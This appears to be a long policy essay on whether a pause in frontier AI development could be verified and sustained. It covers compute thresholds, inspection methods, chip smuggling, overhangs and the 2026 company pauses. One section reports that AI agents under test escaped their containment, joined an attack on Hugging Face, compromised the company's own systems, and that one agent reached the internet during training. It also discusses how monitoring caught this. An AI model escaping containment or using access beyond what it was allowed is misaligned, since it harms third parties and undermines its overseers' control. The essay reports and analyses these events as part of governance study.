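These sums are very large, and geoengineering might cost only $1–10 billion a year, which a single rich country could afford. But AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* acknowledges that it is unclear who would have received the money, which is its main weakness. A cooler planet benefits everyone, and Pfizer could not have charged the world for the lives an earlier vaccine would have saved. Any one actor might have stood to gain closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion.

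This matters a great deal for AI because its developers expect to keep much of the money it makes. In 2023, AI Impacts pointed out that the value at stake in its cases was large compared with the roughly $100 billion a year then going into AI. But four American companies alone planned to spend more than six times that amount in 2026.

Nuclear power shows how restraint on using a technology can slow its development for decades. Costs at first fell as companies built more plants. From about 1970, regulation and protest reduced the number of new plants, so engineers learned less and the technology stayed expensive, which gave people another reason not to build more. Restraint on use may slow AI less, since a company could keep improving a dangerous system without selling it.

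Scientists mostly avoided the subject of geoengineering until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold. A small scientific community can avoid a subject for a long time, but its restraint may depend on the opinion of a few respected people.

Temporary restraint can also last longer than planned. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended operation of its oldest reactors for three months. The suspension became part of a complete phase-out, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. This is encouraging for people who want a short pause on AI, but it also suggests that a pause could last longer than they want.

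### The problem of counting

In an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas asks whether significantly delaying or giving up a powerful technology would be viable if protecting the long-term future required it. He has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which he says still need much more investigation. The length of the list makes it hard to argue that restraint is unheard of, but it doesn't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody knows how many cases are missing or how many of those included really count.

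The historical record makes restraint look less successful than it was, because its successes tend to be hard to see. Technologies that people tried and failed to suppress are easy to name, since they are all around us. A project that a laboratory quietly dropped in 1960 leaves at most a memo in an archive.

Other errors make the record of restraint look better than it is. The 1977 treaty against military weather modification has held, but Sandberg notes that useful weather weapons still don't exist, so states have not had to give up a working weapon. A technology that loses to a better one can also be mistaken for one that was restrained. Batteries were poor until lithium-ion cells arrived, so culture may not be the only reason electric cars were rare for most of the twentieth century.

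The most serious problem with judging from past cases is that many restraints required people to give up little. This can mislead, as a made-up example shows. Suppose people have tried to restrain 100 technologies, 60 that hardly anyone wanted and 40 that rivals wanted badly. Restraint holds for 90% of the first group and 25% of the second, and historians remember every failure but only half of the successes. They would remember 32 successes and 36 failures, which suggests that restraint holds about 47% of the time, well above the 25% for technologies that rivals wanted badly.

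| | Attempts | Successes | Successes remembered | Failures remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone wanted it | 60 | 54 | 27 | 6 |
| Rivals wanted it badly | 40 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 32 | 36 |

The true success rate of restraint is 64%, but the remembered cases suggest 47% because many successes are forgotten. For technologies that rivals badly want, the true rate is 25%, and the remembered cases suggest only 14%. The overall rate of 64% is much too high for these technologies because most past restraint was easy.

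Governments have sometimes blocked valuable technologies for decades. Grace notes that American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, with a short break around the First World War, largely because dairy farmers wanted the ban. These cases show that commercial value alone doesn't guarantee that people will use a technology. However, neither involved a state that feared losing a war to a rival that had the technology.

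### What helped, and whether AI has it

Sandberg concludes from such examples that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, few people want it, and one authority can decide and enforce, and tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply out of sight, the incentives are strong, and many parties are involved.

| What helped | Where it helped | AI in late 2026 |
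|---|---|---|
| Large, visible facilities | Nuclear weapons | Present for frontier training, but less so as training gets cheaper |
| Weak demand | Human cloning | Absent |
| Few decision-makers | The 1974 moratorium | Partly present: a handful of companies, mostly in two countries |
| A good substitute | CFCs | Partly present: weaker or more specialised systems |
| An obvious line to cross | Atmospheric tests | Mostly absent, because capability rises gradually |
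| Acting before an industry exists | Mirror life | Absent for AI in general, though superintelligence does not exist yet |
| A frightening, visible event | The ozone hole | Some incidents, with little damage so far |

AI meets the conditions for enforcing a ban fairly well, but it poorly meets the conditions that make people willing to accept one. The largest gap is in demand, because a substitute helps only if it satisfies the people who wanted the original. A company that hopes to automate most of the economy will not accept a narrower product, such as a better tool for reading X-rays, as a substitute.

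The lack of an obvious line between permitted and prohibited AI development is also a serious problem. AI Impacts points out that anybody can recognise a nuclear power plant early in its construction, while a data centre training a powerful model may look much like one updating a search engine. A treaty could set a limit on compute, as MIRI's draft does, but experts would have to choose that limit and could dispute it, whereas a nuclear explosion is easy to recognise.

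AI Impacts deliberately chose cases in which the harm would fall mainly on other people. An uncontrolled superintelligence would also harm its builders, which gives them more reason for restraint. But this helps only if they believe in the danger, and the Soviet biologists kept making weapons that could have infected their own country.

Sandberg also finds that bans affect research and commerce more than the technology itself, because most researchers and companies work in the open and want to obey the law. Decades of drug prohibition did not stop people from making or taking drugs, but it drastically reduced scientific research on them. Frontier AI comes from large companies with offices, investors and published results, so a law against training more capable systems would probably be effective against them, but much less effective against a secret military project.

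These efforts succeeded despite a fair number of failures. Nine nuclear states is a good result compared with 25, and the ozone layer could recover from several years of illegal CFC-11. AI Impacts warns that if one powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, controls that worked as well as those on nuclear power would still be inadequate. The historical record is fairly encouraging about slowing AI down, but not about ensuring that nobody ever builds a particular system, because there is no case in it where several rivals strongly wanted a technology, could all have built it, and never did.

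## Could a halt be checked, and would it last?

The Biological Weapons Convention failed in the Soviet Union partly because neither side could check on the other. A halt on AI would have the same problem, since countries would need to detect cheating by others. It could also become harder to enforce as technology improves, a problem the convention mostly escaped. A halt that everyone honours today may become unenforceable in five years, when building the same system takes far fewer chips. Inspectors could catch every large project and still miss one small enough to fit in a cupboard.

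### What an inspector can see

Training a frontier model leaves large physical traces. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, with their cooling, draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Only a few factories can make such chips, and the data centres that house the chips give off heat that satellites can photograph. Many people also know about a data centre, and inspectors could interview any of them. Scher and colleagues mention researchers, hardware vendors, and heating and cooling technicians.

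A smaller project leaves smaller traces. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home car chargers. Copying a finished model is even easier to hide, because a trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An idea for a better training method leaves no physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that secret AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips.

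Every method of checking has a gap:

| Method | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from factory to buyer | New chips that go astray | Smuggled chips, older chips, ordinary graphics cards |
| Satellite and power data | Large undeclared sites | Small, scattered or well-hidden sites |
| Inspectors and cameras | Chips leaving a declared site, hidden rooms | Sites nobody has declared |
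| Location reports from the chips themselves | Chips that move | Chips that a state has tampered with |
| Audited records of computing | Banned work on declared chips | Mislabelled work, chips left out of the records |
| Evaluators inside companies | Unreleased models, unsafe practices | Projects elsewhere |
| Informants and intelligence | Some secret projects | Small, loyal teams |

Inspections could start soonest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares them with chips that report their own location. Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but a government would have to let them in. These chips would reduce the number of visits needed, but Scher and colleagues doubt that the security of current chips would withstand an attack by a state. At first, then, an agreement between the United States and China would probably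 depend on each country's inspectors visiting the other's data centres.

Declared sites are easier to check than undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, including inspections during construction to make sure a building has no secret rooms. But its methods for finding undeclared sites would have difficulty detecting data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden, and training spread over many small clusters. The *Mechanisms* paper predicts that cheats would spread out their training in this way under a ban. Companies now train in a few enormous places that are easy to find, but they do so because nobody forbids it, and a cheat may be harder to find.

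Cheats could also use chips in another country. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarises a 2023 debate about pausing AI, quotes Nora Belrose's prediction that illegal laboratories would work remotely on hardware in countries outside the pause. Investigators might find these laboratories by tracing payments for rented chips, but only where banks cooperate.

Chips are already smuggled on a large scale. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, that would buy about 96,000 H100s, which together could perform 10²⁶ operations in under two weeks. This overstates the danger, because smuggled chips cost more and end up with many different buyers, but even a tenth of them in one place could perform that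 many operations in four months. However, the smuggling did show up in trade records, and under a treaty the Chinese government would be helping to look for it, unless the government itself was violating the treaty.

Several weak detection methods can be fairly strong in combination. Suppose four methods each have a 20% chance of finding a hidden site in any given year. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one method finds the site is 59% within a year (1 − 0.8⁴) and 83% within two. The chances would not be fully independent, because a state careful enough to hide from satellites would also vet its staff. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to help, since states would only sign such an agreement if many people were already worried about AI. That is plausible, but the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and the defector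 who revealed its scale did not leave until 17 years after the treaty banning such weapons opened for signature.

### Looking inside the companies

Amodei calls embedded outside evaluators the key step in verifying a slowdown among companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations. Their measurements would include how much of the AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

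The main difficulty in checking a halt is that the evidence most useful to an outside reviewer can also be useful to a developer's competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an early trial in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had a high level of access. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, though METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

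This concern is reasonable and would arise in any halt or slowdown, because the evidence that would best convince a rival that a laboratory has slowed down may also help the rival catch up. Rivals therefore have to take the evaluator's word. OpenAI might accept METR's word, but the Chinese government has much less reason to. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing all of it would not have settled the matter.

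A more exact proposal is to audit how companies use their chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log every job it runs, sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. In their example, a company that uses 64% of its compute to improve capabilities would shift most of that compute to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that capping the share used for capabilities at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and they want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

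The weak points are the logging and the sorting, since a company could leave some chips out of its records or call an experiment safety research. In a fuller version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that the basic audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, and argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, still a large cut from 64%.

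Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, count work that is hard to classify as capabilities research, but treat work that uses very little compute as negligible. Ignoring low-compute work makes sense for slowing a company that owns a huge number of chips, but would be a poor rule for a halt, where a small team with a good idea might matter most.

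### How quickly a compute limit wears out

Even if the checks worked and nobody cheated, a limit on training compute would weaken each year as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cited a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates about sixfold. The table shows how the number of operations needed to train a system that takes 10²⁶ today would fall, and how long the training would take on sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

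| Years from now | Operations needed at 3× a year | Operations needed at 6× a year | Time on sixteen H100s at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 190 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 32 years |
| 2 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 3 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ | 11 months |
| 4 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²² | 8 weeks |
| 5 | 4 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²² | 9 days |

A system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be trained without breaking the draft's ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations after about 2.6 years at the faster rate, or 4.2 years at the slower one. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but at the faster rate they would have to cut it to a sixth every year to keep covering the same systems. After two years, the sixteen-chip limit would have to be less than half a chip, and inspectors would have to consider the graphics cards in gaming computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026),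 a survey of ways to verify agreements through hardware, does not cover consumer graphics cards.

The starting threshold may also be too high. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks a legal threshold of 10²⁶ would miss some capable models, and that the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 15 months of progress.

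backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. The AI Futures Project's plan, for example, assumes that better algorithms are safe to publish because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. A commenter replied that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, so the largest may well have used more. That is fair, but it only buys time. If a dangerous system needs 10²⁷ operations instead of 10²⁶, every date in the six-fold column moves back by the same 15 months.

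### Would a halt slow the algorithms too?

The table assumes that algorithms keep improving as fast during the halt as before, but they would probably improve more slowly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), who is Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithms. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. If he is right, a limit on compute would also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the limit less effective over time.

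Large experiments seem especially important. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which one improvement makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Researchers who could only run small experiments would see a 10% gain and might drop the idea. Even if they kept it, somebody training in secret on a small cluster would get only the 10% gain. Davidson doubts this effect would do much to hold back an intelligence explosion, but he is considering companies that can still use all their chips.

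So a ban on large experiments might slow the erosion considerably, and large experiments are also the ones inspectors can see. Suppose the ban cut the yearly gain from sixfold to 2.4-fold, the square root of six. The compute needed to train the 10²⁶ system would then fall below the 10²⁴ limit after about five years instead of 2.6. But nobody has tested how much progress would slow, and a cheat could still use ideas that researchers have already tried at a large scale.

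AI companies have also considered limiting the result of training instead of the compute. Developers first train a model to predict text, before teaching it to follow instructions, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the average of −ln p over a long text, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Better algorithms don't weaken a limit on loss, because it applies to any model whose loss is too low, however little compute its training used.

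But loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. The gap came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. A limit on loss would push companies towards more of this training, which has alignment problems of its own. Inspectors would also need access to a model to measure its loss, so the limit would do nothing about a model they didn't know existed.

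The loss figures may also show that progress is speeding up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. If AI systems that do research are the cause, the sixfold estimate from 2025 is probably too low.

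*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues for a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. Broader measures of capability also show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. One company's loss curve isn't enough to establish how fast a compute limit would lose its effect, but it makes the slower estimate of threefold a year look optimistic.

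### How many are close behind

A halt is easier to keep if few actors could break it. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first on Epoch's capabilities index, with Google closer to the top than it had been since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). These three American companies are close enough that any of them could take over if another stopped.

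China is not far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, a comparison published on 3 December, Raschka (2026) found that the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A closed American model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other measures show longer gaps between open and closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a larger gap in hacking skills.

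Some sources report China's AI gap with the US as a percentage. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence measured 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October, and Qi cites 2.7% from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. These percentages are hard to interpret. In Raschka's comparison, Kimi scored 337 and the leading closed model 368, a gap of 8% when measured by score or three months when measured by time.

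Amodei's estimate of a 6- to 12-month American lead is longer than most of these. He may be right, since companies have stronger models internally than the ones they release, and test scores can make a trailing developer look closer than it is. Either way, Chinese developers have stayed close with far less hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

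A halt that began now would therefore have to bind perhaps a dozen companies, nearly all of them in two countries. The number would grow as training got cheaper. Performing 10²⁶ operations in six months takes about 6,200 H100s, which cost about $190 million at 2025 prices. After two years of sixfold annual gains in efficiency, the same result would take about 170 chips and $5 million, which a university department or a rich individual could afford.

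Open-weight models add a problem that inspections cannot solve. A halt would stop anyone from building better models, but it could not recall the ones people have already downloaded, which are only months behind the best. People could keep adapting them on clusters too small to notice.

### Would a pause end in a jump?

Bostrom warned that even if everyone kept to a pause, AI might leap forward when the pause ended, because developers would start using all the accumulated chips and methods at once. People would then lose the chance to study AI as it improved gradually. Opponents of a pause call the stored-up hardware an overhang, and Astral Codex Ten lists this overhang among the main objections to the six-month pause that campaigners proposed in 2023.

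The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. If total capacity grows at the same rate, it increases about sixfold in two years, and sixfold yearly gains in algorithms multiply the effect by 36 over the same period. If a ban on large experiments cut the yearly gain from sixfold to 2.4-fold, as supposed earlier, algorithms would multiply the effect by about 5.8 instead.

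| What stops for two years | Growth in hardware | Growth in efficiency | Jump when the pause ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 6× | 36× | About 230× |
| Training runs and new chips | None | 36× | 36× |
| Training runs and large experiments | 6× | 6× | About 38× |
| All of these | None | 6× | 6× |

A pause on training alone would therefore lead to a very large jump in capabilities when it ended, while a broader pause would lead to a jump about as large as one year of algorithmic progress produces now. Concern about this overhang is a reason to prefer the broader pause, or no pause at all, to a pause on training alone.

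The first row is probably exaggerated, because companies buy chips to use them. In Larsen and Dean's example, 64% of a company's compute goes to improving its models. A pause would leave most of those chips idle, and investors would have less reason to pay for more, unless customer demand grew fast enough to fill the gap.

Governments could also end a pause gradually, by raising the limit in small steps. This is the most convincing reply, since the jump only happens if the whole limit is lifted at once. Belrose doubted that governments would manage it, because she argued that politicians would be under pressure to end the pause as soon as possible if countries outside it were catching up. A gradual ending is therefore much more likely if the pause includes every country that could overtake the others.

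OpenAI's recent history may be a small example of an overhang. If gw is right, pretraining stalled there for two years while ideas and chips accumulated, and loss then fell seven times as fast as before. Yet the broad capability indices stayed on trend. This is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI was improving its models by other means during the stall, so we can infer little about what would follow two years without any progress.

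A pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Matthew Barnett argued in the 2023 debate that a pause might continue well past its planned end, and would then either collapse and release the progress it had held back or need increasingly harsh enforcement. Astral Codex Ten agreed that any pause would have to be temporary, because people would eventually be able to train a dangerous system on a laptop and governments would be unwilling to confiscate laptops. It used a forecasting tool that then predicted transformative AI in 2040, and found that even drastic restrictions on computing power delayed the date to 2070 at the latest.

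## Do rivals slow down when they say they want to?

AI companies spent much of 2026 warning that their industry was moving too fast, and some of them stopped part of their own work. These events are more direct evidence about AI than a game-theory model or the history of another technology, though they cover only about five months. OpenAI twice stopped part of its work alone, although premise 3 of the six-step argument implies that no company would, since each rival gains by continuing no matter what the others do.

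### OpenAI's two pauses

In July, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed environment, and hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company then paused training for two weeks, starting in late July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the details on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the newest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI also stopped research runs in which models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then cleared them one by one.

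OpenAI had another reason to slow down in early August, when it found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the level of hacking ability that its safety policy calls Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) reports that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never before paused development over safety. So a promise that OpenAI made before it knew what it would have to give up did have some effect, though a brief one. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it would slow Astra down, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and had the model on sale by 11 September.

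On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, though the wider pause probably began slightly later than the 20th.

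| | Late July to August | 20 September to 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The Hugging Face attack, and Astra's hacking ability | An agent reached the internet during training |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and some research runs | All training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and safety tests | ChatGPT, the service for developers, product launches |
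| Condition for restarting | Stronger isolation and monitoring | A confirmed repair and further attack tests |
| What remained stopped | The largest planned reinforcement learning run, as of 18 August | The run in which the agent escaped |

Kahn concluded from the September escape that OpenAI's improvements after July had been insufficient. That is fair about containment, but the monitoring worked. According to OpenAI's account in 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, an alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. The earlier pause had apparently improved safety somewhat, but OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

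### Why OpenAI stopped, and what its rivals did

Self-interest can largely explain these pauses. The July agents damaged OpenAI as well as Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says they compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. A company has good reason to stop a training run that is attacking its own computers, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI also risked losing staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit, arguing that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

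*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the pauses are stronger evidence that a company will stop after an accident than that it will stop to prevent one, and with superintelligence there might be no chance to stop afterwards.

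Anthropic did not match the August pause. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause unnecessary. It did make smaller changes after incidents of its own. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments, and paused non-essential training. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared that month to a caution flag in a motor race, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement.

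OpenAI's two pauses added up to about 25 days. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, passing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it paused "at a real competitive cost", and it might have been ahead without the pauses. Still, a company at the frontier stopped much of its most important work for over three weeks and was level with its closest rival two months later. This is evidence against the strong claim that anyone who stops even briefly can no longer compete, but it is little evidence about the effects of a six-month stop.

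### The call for a slowdown

OpenAI's leaders were asking for a slower industry before Amodei published his essay on 12 September. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the industry would slow down. Later that week, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call within a day or so of its publication. In July, Hassabis had already proposed an industry body to test frontier models.

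More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter calling for a slowdown. In August, Axios reported that the frontier companies had joined in signing another letter, Pacing the Frontier, though Siegler suggested that the support might come from some of their employees rather than the companies. An employee's signature does not commit a company to delay anything. But a company that ignores its researchers may lose them, and they are hard to replace.

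Investors put pressure on the companies not to slow down. Martin notes that AI shares fell in the week after the essay, while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Some investors evidently thought that a slowdown might happen, or at least that the warnings were bad for business. Martin also cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a serious slowdown would affect far more people than the companies' owners. This gives a government a reason unrelated to China to oppose a slowdown.

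Altman said that OpenAI would delay its public listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu reports that it was also seeking at least $30 billion privately, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The delay would be a more convincing sacrifice if the company had needed to raise money from public investors. Anthropic went ahead with its listing. In its prospectus, it laid out a path to more than $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

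Even companies that trust each other may not be free to agree on a slowdown. American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products looks a lot like one. A good motive may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price, rejecting its argument that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The law applies to agreements, so one or more companies can still pause if each decides independently. Agreeing on common testing standards is probably safer legally than agreeing to slow development. Congress could remove the difficulty by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law or by requiring a slowdown itself.

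The law therefore makes it safer for a company to slow down alone than by agreement with its rivals, even though slowing down alone puts it at the greatest competitive disadvantage. The law also gives a company that never wanted to slow down a respectable excuse. A company that sincerely wants a joint limit should ask Congress for an exemption or a law. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for government help with pacing, which is some evidence of their sincerity.

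### How the governments answered

President Trump refused to slow development, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He explained, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

What he offered instead was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

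1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

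None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord is evidence that rivals will agree to inspection, at least when it is voluntary and the president is present, but not that they will give up any progress. It might still help later, because a company would need outside auditors before it could believe a rival's promise to slow down.

In the week before the accord, Trump and Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. This gives the two countries a basis for an incident hotline, which one could use to warn the other that a system had escaped or explain that an attack by AI agents was an accident. A hotline would be useful even in a race, since neither country gains from a war that starts by mistake, so we could infer very little from such an agreement about whether either would accept a limit on development.

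China's public response to the slowdown proposal was hostile. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only hamper global governance of AI, and TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Beijing called the proposal part of a "Cold War playbook". The experts in Qi's article were blunter. Ma Jihua, who studies the telecom industry, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that "no company will actually slow down." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose enormous investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.

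*Global Times* is a state-run newspaper, so these quotations are better evidence of the message Beijing wanted to send than of what its officials privately believe. The suspicion is still reasonable, because Amodei called for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls on China in his essay.

Trump thought a slowdown would help China, and the Chinese experts thought it would help America. Both can be right, because they had different slowdowns in mind. If only American companies slow down, China catches up. If everybody slows down equally, the Americans keep their lead, and if chip controls slow China further, the lead grows. Trump objects to the first outcome and the Chinese experts object to the other two, so none would satisfy both sides. The enforced tie that the AI Futures Project recommends would not satisfy both sides either, because the United States would have to give up a lead that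 Trump has said it will keep.

### What companies released, and what they delayed

The calls had no visible effect on the models released in the following two months. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. According to Epoch, the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gain would take about four months, but Fable 5.2 improved on GPT-6 Astra by five points in about two.

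The Next Web reported that Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. This is a small sacrifice, but Moonshot made it while competing with American companies and without a treaty requiring it.

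New releases are a poor early test of whether anyone has slowed down, because companies start building a model months before they sell it. Much of the work on the autumn's models probably came before the September calls. Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January at the earliest, but that delay can only affect models it releases in 2027. The same is true of most of what OpenAI lost in its pauses.

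The delays companies have reported so far add up to weeks, or a couple of months at most. Most of the evidence for them comes from the companies themselves, and a company that is short of chips can call the resulting delay a safety measure. OpenAI was short of chips in September, when demand for Astra led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Siegler listed a chip shortage among the cynical explanations for the August lull, along with cutting costs before a stock listing. A shortage does not explain why OpenAI abandoned a training run or published an embarrassing report about it, but it may have made pausing easier.

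### Dilemma, self-interest or slow coordination?

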